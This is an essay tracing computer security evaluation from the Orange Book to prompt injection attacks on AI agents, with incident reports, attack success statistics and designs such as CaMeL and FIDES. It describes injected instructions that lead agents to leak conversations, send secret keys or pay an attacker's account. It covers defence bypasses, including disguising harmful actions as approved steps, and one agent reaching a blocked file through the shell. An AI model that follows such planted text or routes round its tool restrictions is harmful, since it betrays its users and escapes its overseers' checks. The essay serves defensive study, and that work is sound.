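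Export controls made the market smaller still. They were strictest for operating systems at B3 and A1, the classes with the highest costs to recover. The government did not want foreign powers to examine these systems in detail, and it worried that well-protected computers abroad would make American intelligence gathering harder. Both concerns made sense for national security, but the controls worked against the centre's aim of making secure systems widely available.

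The centre was renamed "National" in 1985 partly to enlarge the market by bringing in civilian agencies and companies. Civil liberties groups objected to a bigger role for the NSA, and the government dropped the more controversial parts of the plan after a hostile reaction in Congress. Most civilian buyers were content with C-class features anyway and did not think they faced attackers who would justify paying for proofs.

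### European criteria and the Common Criteria

The American centre did not evaluate products from foreign companies, which is partly why several European countries wrote their own criteria. In 1990 France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published a joint draft, the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC). The Orange Book had used a single rating to cover both a product's features and the evidence that they worked. ITSEC rated the features separately and graded the evidence from E0 to E6, so a simple device that lacked the features required for A1 could in principle reach E6.

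ITSEC evaluations soon outnumbered Orange Book evaluations. In *Trends in Government Endorsed Security Product Evaluations*, Smith counted 242 evaluations on the American, British and Australian lists between 1984 and 1999. The yearly average rose from about three in the 1980s to 30 after 1994, and most of the growth came from ITSEC. Orange Book evaluations stayed at around five in a typical year, which matches Lipner's figures. From 1996 on, fewer than a quarter of all evaluations took place in the United States, even though many of the products were American.

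Cost was one reason. The usual estimate for an ITSEC evaluation roughly comparable to B1 was $1 million, well under half of what the American manufacturer had reported. Manufacturers could also describe the features their product already had and be rated on those, without adding features their customers did not want. Commercial laboratories did the evaluations, so their number did not depend on the size of one government office. The British government also enforced its rule that agencies buy evaluated security products, which Smith says the American government did not do.

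A manufacturer that sold on both sides of the Atlantic might still need two evaluations. Windows NT, for example, received a C2 rating in 1995 and an ITSEC rating in 1996. The NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (formerly the National Bureau of Standards) had drafted a replacement for the Orange Book in December 1992. At a 1993 workshop on the draft, described in the *Information Technology Security Workshop Proceedings*, they announced that they would work with Canada and the Europeans on a single set of Common Criteria. In 1998 Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to accept many of one another's evaluations. The Common Criteria became an international standard in 1999, and the US government withdrew the Orange Book and its companion volumes, the Department of Defense Computer Security Center's *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985), on 1 January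 2000.

The new system followed the European approach, with seven assurance levels called EAL 1 to EAL 7. It handled 200 to 300 products a year from about 2008, far more than the Orange Book had. Most of those products were rated EAL 4 or below. Smith's 2013 talk cites a 2006 government audit that put the cost of an EAL 4 evaluation at $150,000 to $350,000 and the time at nine to 25 months. Smith also compared the lists of evaluated products with product reviews in security magazines from 2003 and 2004, and estimated that only 3 to 6 percent of the reviewed products had been evaluated. For firewalls the share was closer to 20 percent.

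Evaluation was now cheaper than in the 1980s, but it was hard to show that customers got much for the money. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that evaluation had some benefit but was not cost-effective. From the late 1990s, independent researchers published security flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products seemed to do no better than unevaluated ones. The countries running the scheme eventually concluded that the detailed design reviews, which required so much documentation, brought no benefit.

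In March 2014 the National Information Assurance Partnership, the American office in charge, announced that broad evaluation of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify its cost, and that it would limit evaluations to prescribed tests of specific features. Its *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2022) is a later version of requirements it issued in 2015. Operating systems are therefore still evaluated, but evaluators no longer try to judge how well the whole system is built.

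### Did the criteria improve security?

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good. He credits it with making manufacturers more aware of security and with starting a process that led to international cooperation. But he thinks it led researchers and manufacturers to waste years on mandatory access control, formal models and paperwork. In his view, the government was too small a customer to change how the industry built its products. Lipner had experience with both the standard and its effects on manufacturers, since he had reviewed drafts of the Orange Book and later cancelled Digital's secure VAX.

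Faigin (2013), in *Musings on a Book of Orange*, is more positive about the lower classes. He credits "C2 by '92" with getting access control, logging and the clearing of reused storage into more systems, and thinks it was one reason that Windows NT, on which today's Windows is based, had stronger security. A veteran of the early evaluations replied to him that the rated products were essentially a failure but the programme as a whole was a great success. Engineers had learned about security from it and carried its ideas and a common vocabulary from one company to the next.

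None of them thinks the higher classes succeeded in the market. They disagree mostly about C2 and whether manufacturers would have added the same controls without it. Lipner calls that an open question.

The IBM packages provide some evidence for each side. All three were on sale by May 1982, before the Orange Book came out, so customers were already paying for most of what C2 required. That suggests the controls were spreading anyway. But RACF had no guarantee against leftover data, and IBM had decided that the fix was not worth the loss of speed. If IBM later added the fix to get a C2 rating, then the criteria led to an improvement that customer demand had not. IBM's development records from after 1984 would show whether and why it added the fix.

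Early design documents for Windows NT might likewise show whether Microsoft planned the logging and access controls before it decided to seek a rating. Historians could also look at foreign manufacturers in the 1980s, whose systems the American centre would not evaluate. If those systems gained the same controls at about the same time, Lipner's doubts would look justified. The comparison gets much harder after 1990, because ITSEC borrowed heavily from the Orange Book. It would also matter whether anyone used the controls, and Faigin suspects that most people have never set an access list or opened the event log.

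Experts also disagree about whether high assurance works at all. On a panel in 2013, Schell argued that a properly evaluated system should never need a security patch, and he and some NSA veterans said that one Multics machine at the agency had run for 20 years without any. Smith was unconvinced because nobody had shown that the machine stayed secure during those years, and the Multics systems he had used did get fixes.

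Smith had worked on LOCK, an A1-style system whose trusted computing base took 211,000 hours of labour, or more than 100 person-years. When his company built a mail filter on top of it for the military, he compared the flaws that two teams found over 90 days. The ordinary testers found far more than the assurance team. But the count included every kind of flaw, and the formal methods were meant to find only violations of the security policy, so the result does not show that the formal work was useless. Schell replied that LOCK's developers had not followed the A1 process correctly, which Smith disputed. A fair test would have given equally skilled attackers the same number of hours on similar systems from different classes and compared what they found. With only four A1 evaluations in 15 years, there were hardly enough systems for such a test.

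## Attacks and fixes for AI agents since 2022

Much like the time-sharing programmers, the companies that built AI agents started by blocking attacks after someone found them. They have tried special instructions, extra training and separate detectors. These fixes work fairly well against known attacks, and some attack success rates fell sharply during 2026. Attackers who study a particular fix and keep trying have usually got past it.

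### From misbehaving chatbots to hidden instructions

In September 2022, people on Twitter showed that they could make programs built on the language model GPT-3 ignore their developers' instructions by typing new ones directly into the programs. The programmer Simon Willison named this attack prompt injection that month, after SQL injection. The attacks rarely did more than embarrass the developers.

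In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described a more dangerous form of prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. They showed that an attacker could leave instructions in a web page or an email for someone else's model to read, and demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The victim was now an ordinary user who had typed nothing unusual. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, is the main threat to agents.

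### Delimiters, training and detectors

The first fixes were extra sentences in the model's instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts how developers would add a short line turning off some feature, and attackers would add another turning it back on. By 2024 researchers had more careful versions. Spotlighting uses delimiters to show the model which text to trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so the model is less likely to lose track of the request.

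Other researchers changed the model itself. StruQ (2024) and Meta SecAlign (2025) train a model on examples of injected instructions so that it learns to ignore them. A third group added a detector that checks the model's input or output. The detector is usually a small language model trained to tell harmless text from known attacks, and the system blocks whatever it flags. Detectors are popular partly because a company can add one to an existing product without retraining the model.

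A few defences depend on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. MELON, for example, runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from something the agent read rather than from the user, so MELON treats it as an attack.

Most of these defences stopped nearly every attack in their inventors' own tests, which mostly used fixed lists of attacks that had worked on earlier models.

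### Two incidents in commercial products

Meanwhile, security researchers were breaking into agents that people already used. Christodorescu and colleagues collected eleven such attacks and classified them all as failures to control where information went. Most also involved an agent with more access than its task needed. Johann Rehberger, a coauthor, had found and reported the two described here.

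The first, in 2024, affected the ChatGPT app for Apple computers. The app's memory stored facts about the user between conversations. An instruction hidden in a web page or document could get into this memory and make the app send all the user's later conversations to the attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a later paper on the same eleven attacks, identifies several missing rules. One would have prevented outside text from changing a memory that the app treated as the user's own preferences. Others would have limited which servers the app could contact and when, and stopped it from sending private conversations to an unknown server.

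In September 2024, OpenAI updated the app to stop the theft that Rehberger had demonstrated, by blocking the route through which the conversations left. The first rule was still missing, because outside text could still add entries to the memory.

The second incident, in 2025, involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for the user's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers. But it could run a list of other commands without asking, and one of these could also send data out. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read a developer's secret keys and use that command to send them out. Anthropic narrowed the list that June.

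That repair was permanent, but it depended on someone noticing the command. A general rule barring an agent from sending anything to an outside server after reading a secret file would have covered commands nobody had thought of. It would have served the same purpose as Bell and LaPadula's star property.

### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried adaptive attacks on twelve published defences. Two dealt mainly with jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its maker's rules. The rest dealt wholly or partly with prompt injection.

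The team used four methods, three of them automated. In the one they used most against prompt injection defences, a language model wrote a batch of attacks, a program scored how well each worked, and the model revised the best ones. The fourth method was an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to write attacks by hand.

| Type of defence | Example | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
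|---|---|---|
| Delimiters and repeated requests | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

The rows come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the defences, but they contrast clearly with earlier results. Against a standard set of fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1%, and Meta SecAlign had let through 2%.

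Training models on known attacks failed because new attacks differed too much from the old ones. Weissman had found that testers in the 1970s were best at spotting the kinds of flaw they had seen before, and the models had the same limitation. Detectors were hard to tune because many successful injections read like routine office notices about company policy. A detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of genuine mail.

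Human contestants did better than the automated attacks. On a selected group of scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could withstand a determined attacker and deliberately did not study how much effort an attack takes. They gave their programs plenty of computing power and, in the detector tests, the detector's confidence score after each try. Karger and Schell, by contrast, had reported both the hours and the computer charges for breaking into Multics, which gave the Air Force some idea of who could afford to do it.

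### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

The best evidence on effort comes from a three-week competition run by Gray Swan, a security company, with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants shared $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attack attempts against 13 models, whose names they could not see.

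The organisers wrote 41 scenarios and used four only for a trial round. In each, an agent was partway through an ordinary task, such as sorting email or fixing a bug, and the participant controlled one piece of the material it would read next. To win, the participant had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. A program checked the action in most scenarios, and a language model usually judged the reply.

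Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. They succeeded against every model, least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%, or about one in 200 attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%, or about one in 12). They succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scored scenarios and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13.

These rates count only the attacks that stayed hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. The most robust models did so in 1% to 3% of attempts.

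More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared the success rates with scores on a difficult science test and found only a weak relationship, which could easily have been chance. The developer mattered more, probably because of how each company trains its models. An earlier contest on the same platform, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), had similar results.

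The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. This is some evidence of an endless supply of flaws, since new attacks should have become harder to find as the weeks passed if each model had only a few weaknesses. But the evidence is weaker because nobody repaired the models during the contest, and participants could make small changes to an attack that had already worked.

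Attacks that participants wrote for one model also worked on others. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time when the researchers reran them on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One participant's family of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

Dziemian and colleagues regard their success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually lack both advantages. But participants varied widely in skill, and a few produced a large share of the successes, so a team of only the best participants could have achieved higher rates under the same rules.

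Gray Swan had run six rounds of the competition by August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and later opened a three-week bounty for attacks on agents in commercial use.

### Injection rates in 2026

Gray Swan also turns successful attacks from its competitions into a fixed test. The version Anthropic used in September 2026 contained 1,804 attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the report on safety and performance tests released with the model, puts an attacker's chance of success within 15 tries at 1.0%, compared with 6.5% for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. Among other companies' models, the lowest figure was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

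The comparison between companies was not quite even, because Anthropic's models ran with its general misuse filters but without its special safeguards against injection, while the others probably ran with their makers' usual protections. The improvement among Anthropic's own models is easier to trust. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than those of Claude Opus 5 on every injection test.

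OpenAI has also reported progress, although it varies with the route of attack. In August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described low failure rates when attackers typed into the chat and higher ones when attacks came through tools and outside content, the route that matters most for agents.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen have become much better at resisting attacks. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6. Without safeguards, an attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Safeguards lowered the 200-try figure to 57.1%. The two 200-try figures correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number Anthropic used in September. In the September test, an attacker with 200 tries at each scenario beat Claude Fable 5.1 in only two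 of them, with or without the injection safeguards. This comparison between the two models assumes that the attackers were about equally good.

Tests of programming agents show how much this proviso matters. Anthropic ran them with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the same 40 scenarios it later attacks. In 2026 Gray Swan built a stronger version, with longer training and more varied attacks, and Anthropic ran both versions against the same models. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with the models' extended reasoning turned on. The probes in the last column are a safeguard that inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

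| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Claude Opus 5 stopped 97% of the earlier attacker's attempts but only 9% of the stronger attacker's, with everything else unchanged. The stronger attacker eventually succeeded in at least 35 of the 40 scenarios against every model in the table, even with probes.

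An unrelated safety feature explains Claude Fable 5.1's results. Anthropic screens requests to the model for anything that might help with hacking and passes suspicious ones to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The stronger version of Shade succeeded only on requests that the older model handled. At 200 attempts for each of 40 scenarios, the published percentages imply that nearly nine out of ten attempts handled by Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded. Screening for one kind of misuse had made another kind easier, much as repairs to Multics sometimes introduced new holes.

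Claude Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 of the requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. This is encouraging, but the filter had already removed the attempts that looked most like hacking, which may have been the most effective. The test does not show how the model would have handled them.

Prompt injections from fixed sets of attacks now succeed less often, as do those from at least one attacker that learns, when the target is an agent that works through a screen. But success rates are not falling reliably when attackers keep improving. In February, every attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted programming test failed, even after 200 attempts. Seven months later, a better attacker succeeded most of the time against a newer model in the same family, although the scenarios may have differed.

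### How much robustness is enough?

Some of this evidence supports relying on better models. Shade is trained on the exact scenarios it will face and can fail 199 times undetected, advantages that criminals seldom have. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up and risk detection with each attempt. Even Nasr and colleagues think detectors are worth having because they stop careless attackers. If an agent reads public web pages and can't send or change anything, an occasional failure may do little harm.

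The argument is weaker for agents that can read private data and act on it. An attacker can send one email with a hidden instruction to a thousand inboxes instead of repeatedly targeting the same person. If each agent has an independent 0.1% chance of following the instruction, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will. The 0.1% is the attack success rate for a single try against Claude Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's fixed test, the best result in the comparison.

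*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. It cites about a decade of research in which attackers repeatedly broke such defences in image-recognition programs, and the similar record for language models since. It also states that attackers have succeeded without much extra effort. The competition results do not fully support this claim, because attackers needed roughly 17 times as many attempts per success against Claude Opus 4.5 as against Gemini 2.5 Pro. That much extra effort would deter some attackers, though probably not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

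In December 2025, OpenAI warned that prompt injection might never go away, as did David C in a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. OpenAI, writing about its Atlas web browser, compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which nobody expects to eliminate. It was still trying to make attacks rarer, and had trained an automated attacker to find new ones before outsiders did.

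These positions are closer than they sound. OpenAI and Anthropic both train their models to resist injection and add other safeguards, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that a more robust model leaves less for those other safeguards to do. The main disagreement is over whether an agent should be able to do something dangerous when the model's training is the only safeguard. The results from the stronger version of Shade suggest that it should not, at least where an attacker has a good reason to keep trying.

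### A tendency is harder to patch than a bug

As in the 1970s, products have passed their makers' tests but failed against outsiders who studied them, and skilled people have found attacks that automatic tools missed.

The holes that Karger and Schell found in Multics were in particular routines or circuits, and an attack on one normally worked every time until someone repaired it. With AI agents, the same injection may succeed on one try and fail on the next. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models where they had originally worked, many failed, although they still succeeded at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models.

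Developers can collect successful prompt injection attacks, but they have nothing like the list of 22 open problems that Saltzer and Hunt kept for Multics. Each attack is an example of a model's general tendency to follow instructions found in text, and there is no line of code to correct. More training can weaken the tendency, and tests can then estimate how often it still appears against a particular attacker. Nobody has found a change to training that removes prompt injection the way MIT's programmers could remove a whole class of flaw by copying a user's data before checking it.

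Developers cannot simply train agents to ignore instructions in outside text, because agents need to follow some of them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent learns to use a new tool by reading its documentation, which is outside text full of instructions. An agent summarising one software issue may also be right to follow a link to another. Whether following an instruction is a mistake depends on who wrote it and how far it departs from what the user asked for. In Multics, by contrast, no user ever needed the supervisor to skip an access check.

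Attacks on AI agents are also easier to write and reuse than attacks on early computers were. Karger and Schell's attacks required experience with Multics and would have been useless on an IBM machine. Prompt injections are often written in plain English, and the best ones work on models from several companies.

Modern developers can run hundreds of thousands of attacks in a few weeks and release an improved model a few months later, while Honeywell's customers sometimes waited years for a repair. But developers have to test each new model from the beginning, because they can't assume it will resist everything the last one did. Claude Opus 5 did worse than Claude Sonnet 5 against both versions of Shade, although Opus is the larger and more expensive line.

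## Reference monitors built for AI agents

A secure operating system can run a hostile program safely because it checks every access the program attempts. Since 2023, researchers have tried the same approach with AI agents. They assume an attacker may control what the language model does, and they put ordinary software between the model and its tools to decide which actions go ahead. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model the way an operating system treats an untrusted process. In benchmark tests, these designs have blocked most attacks, but agents that use them usually complete fewer of the user's tasks.

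### An invoice with planted instructions

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to pay the invoice that a supplier, Harbour Print, emailed this week. The real bill is for $480, payable to account A, which is already listed in the office's accounting system. But an attacker has taken over the supplier's mailbox and sent a doctored copy. The attacker added an instruction to forward the manager's last ten emails to an outside address, and a notice that Harbour Print has changed banks and now uses account B.

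The forwarding instruction calls for an action the manager never requested, and the new account number changes a detail of one the manager did request. An unprotected agent may act on both.

### The dual-model pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the agent's work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees text from outside. A quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools, stores outside text under variable names, and gives the privileged model only the names.

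The invoice would go through three steps:

1. The privileged model asks for the supplier's latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as EMAIL.
2. The privileged model asks for the amount and account number in EMAIL. The controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the answers as AMOUNT and ACCOUNT.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to pay AMOUNT to ACCOUNT.

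The forwarding instruction fails. The quarantined model might follow it but cannot send mail, and the privileged model never reads it. The account change succeeds, because the quarantined model returns account B and the controller pays the attacker. The pattern protects the agent's choice of actions but not their details.

Willison called the solution "pretty bad" for other reasons. It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

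### CaMeL

In 2025 Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a system designed to protect those details as well. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. Before anything reads the email, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice, it might look like this:

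```
email   = find_email("Harbour Print invoice")
amount  = ask_quarantined_model("Amount due?", email)
account = ask_quarantined_model("Account number?", email)
send_money(to=account, amount=amount)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program one line at a time. It tags each value with its source and who may read it, and any value computed from another inherits its tags. The amount and the account number are therefore both tagged as coming from the email.

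Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks the tags and values against a policy. Suppose the policy allows payments to accounts the office already knows and requires the manager's approval for any other. Account B is new, so the interpreter pauses for the manager's approval, which a payment to account A would not have needed. The forwarding instruction has no effect, because no line of the program sends mail.

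This protection depends on someone writing the payment rule and on the manager reading the question properly. The CaMeL paper lists both as limitations. Users must write and maintain policies, and people who see too many approval requests may start approving them all, as many users of the military's SIGMA message system did in the 1970s.

CaMeL's main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that has 97 tasks in four simulated settings and plants instructions in the material the agent reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and that none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

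It was not designed to stop attacks that only change text, such as an instruction to write a misleading summary. Its developers demonstrated two ways to bypass the tags and leak information, one of which involved deliberately triggering an error. Both are modern versions of the covert channels that troubled the designers of security kernels.

### FIDES

A program written in advance does not suit a task whose next step depends on what the agent finds. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the usual loop of acting and observing but labels all the data in it.

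Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label listing who may read it. Anything the agent makes from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is. Only people allowed to read all of the pieces may read the result, so if A, B and C may read one piece and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read the combination. The labels serve the same purpose as Biba's integrity rules and the Bell–LaPadula secrecy rules.

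In a simple version of this scheme, the conversation takes on the label of everything the model has read. Once the agent reads the email, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and a check before each tool call blocks the payment and every other consequential action. Biba's less strict rules had the same drawback. FIDES avoids it by storing any result that would lower the conversation's label in a variable, so the model sees only the variable's name. An isolated model can answer questions about the variable's contents, as in the dual-model pattern.

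| Item in the invoice task | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Text of the email, stored in a variable | Untrusted | The manager and the supplier |
| Amount and account number taken from the email | Untrusted | The manager and the supplier |
| The model's decision to make a payment | Trusted | Anyone |

A strict policy could require both the decision to pay and the account number to come from trusted sources. FIDES would then refuse to pay account B. It would also refuse to pay account A if the number came from the email, because the label records where a value came from, not whether it is correct.

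To get the real bill paid, FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to, for example, one name from a list of 16 approved suppliers. The agent would then look up that supplier's account in the accounting system. The email can now contribute at most four bits of information (log₂ 16), which is enough to select the wrong supplier but not to introduce account B.

The forwarding instruction fails for two reasons. If the model opened the variable and read it, the conversation would become untrusted and the check would block it from sending mail. The outside address is also missing from the list of people who may read the manager's emails.

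On AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and none against FIDES. Adding the same checks to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack, so the main benefit of FIDES was that it usually completed more tasks than the ordinary agent with the checks on. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed without attacks.

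| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office email and calendar | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Performance fell on the banking tasks because many of them ask the agent to read a file and do what it says. In the travel tasks, the checks rarely interfered, but GPT-4o had trouble using variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's score on the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%, so current models would probably lose less performance.

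The test favored FIDES in two ways. The researchers marked as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use, whereas a real office would have to guess which fields to mark. Their policies also did not check the details of tool calls, so a changed account number inside a variable might not have been blocked.

### Monitors that check each action

Progent, another design from 2025, checks each tool call against written rules and needs no labels. For the invoice, the rules might allow payments of up to $500 to account A and forbid sending mail. Progent can run between an existing agent and its tools without changes to the agent. Narisetty and colleagues report that it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. But a language model writes the rules and can loosen them after reading what the tools return, so an attacker can try to get it to allow payments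 to the new bank account by describing the account as routine in that output.

Several designs from 2026 check individual details more closely. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes ROPE as allowing a sensitive value only if software can trace it to the user, a source the user authorised or an official record. ROPE would therefore accept account A from the accounting system but reject account B from the email.

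*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) goes further with a system called CXI, which requires separate permission for each important field, for the exact effect of the action and for carrying it out. For a payment based on an email, the payee would have to come from trusted records. The amount could come from the email once trusted code had confirmed that it was a number within a set limit, but that approval would not extend to any other field. The permission to pay would work only once, so the email could not trigger a second payment. Agents using CXI safely completed 231 of 400 coding tasks, and CXI let no unauthorised action through.

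| Design | Label on account B | Check before payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-model pattern | None | None | Pays the attacker |
| CaMeL | From the email | The account must be known, or the manager must approve it | Asks the manager |
| FIDES, strict policy | Untrusted | The account must be trusted | Refuses |
| Progent | None | The account and amount must match the task's rules | Refuses, unless the model loosens the rules |
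| CXI | From the email | The account, the amount and the payment itself each need permission | Refuses |

All five stop the forwarding instruction in this example.

Checking one action at a time can miss a harmful sequence. An agent might be allowed to read a private message, write to a file and send that file to a colleague, and an attacker could combine the three to leak the message. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that records what has happened during a session. Its developers tried 24 attack variants designed with full knowledge of the monitor, and it blocked 23. The one that worked was spread over several sessions. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) warns that recognising harmful sequences may require statistical methods, which would bring back some of the uncertainty these designs were meant to remove.

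### Harder tasks and adaptive attackers

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentDojo favours designs that plan ahead, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require a change of plan along the way. All 60 tasks in the AgentDyn benchmark require one, and each also includes a helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a request to log in before checking out. None of the defences tested was both secure and useful enough for real work. CaMeL completed far fewer tasks because it relied on its first plan, and Progent had difficulty generating accurate rules for a larger set of tools.

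*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found a similar trade-off. On a new set of test cases, CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove planted instructions, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have let through one attack and PromptArmor three.

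Adaptive attacks are a more demanding test, and they had already defeated most of the model-level defences. Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe tried one on Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. The adaptive attack, which presented the harmful action as a routine, already-approved step, succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The disguise may have made the agent less likely to act on the instruction, so the low success rate could reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Under the standard attack, Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed from 45% to 27% and needed about 15 times as many model calls. LaunchSafe is building its own products on this approach, and its tests covered only eight user tasks in each of three settings.

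*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a university-led test of ten defences on five models, supports the result. A language model rewrote injections with only each attempt's success or failure as feedback. With GPT-4o-mini, five of the defences had kept the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks close to zero, but only Progent did so against the rewritten attacks. Attacks worked best when users let the outside text choose the action, as in "do whatever this email asks". The invoice request is safer because it names the action and leaves only the details to the email.

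Some attacks still get through, mostly by using permissions the agent already has. *A2M* (2026) tested optimised attacks on an agent with checks modelled on FIDES. The full success rate fell to between 11% and 23% for three kinds of attack, whereas Costa and colleagues found a rate of zero when they tested FIDES on fixed attacks.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) explains one reason. A monitor that checks only permissions will let an agent send any secret through a channel it is allowed to use, even if outsiders can see that channel. For example, the invoice agent could put private data in the payment reference. When attackers stayed within the agent's permissions, secrets leaked in 3 of 26 tests with DelegateGuard, compared with 18 for an unrestricted agent. A filter that inspected the content stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate messages.

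Plans written in advance have a related weakness, which *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls branch steering. A plan might have the agent add a late fee if an invoice is overdue. An attacker cannot add a step to the plan but can fake an overdue notice to make the agent add the fee.

### Always invoked, tamper-proof and small enough to verify

The Anderson panel's three requirements for a reference monitor apply well to these designs.

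| Design | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Small enough to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-model pattern | Yes, if every tool call goes through the controller | Yes, while no outside text reaches the privileged model | The controller is simple but enforces very little |
| CaMeL | Yes, for every step of the program | The email cannot alter the program or the tags | Perhaps the interpreter, but each office's policies need a separate review |
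| FIDES | Yes, before every tool call | Only if the labels are right | The check is simple, but the labelling code for each tool adds to it |
| Progent | Yes, before every tool call | Partly, because outside text can influence the rules | The rule checker is, but the model that writes the rules is not |
| CXI | Yes, for actions that pass through its gate | Yes, if the host computer and the policy are sound | Less so with each new kind of action, which needs its own validator |

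FIDES and CXI come closest to solving the invoice problem, because each can pay the real bill without relying on any account information in the email. CaMeL can do the same with a good policy. Progent is the easiest to add to an existing agent, but it relies on a model at the point an attacker would most want to target.

An agent often has more than one way to get the same result, but the entries for "always invoked" assume it has only one. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Ring-0 by Default* that when a coding agent's file tool blocked it from writing to a file, the agent could still do so through the shell.

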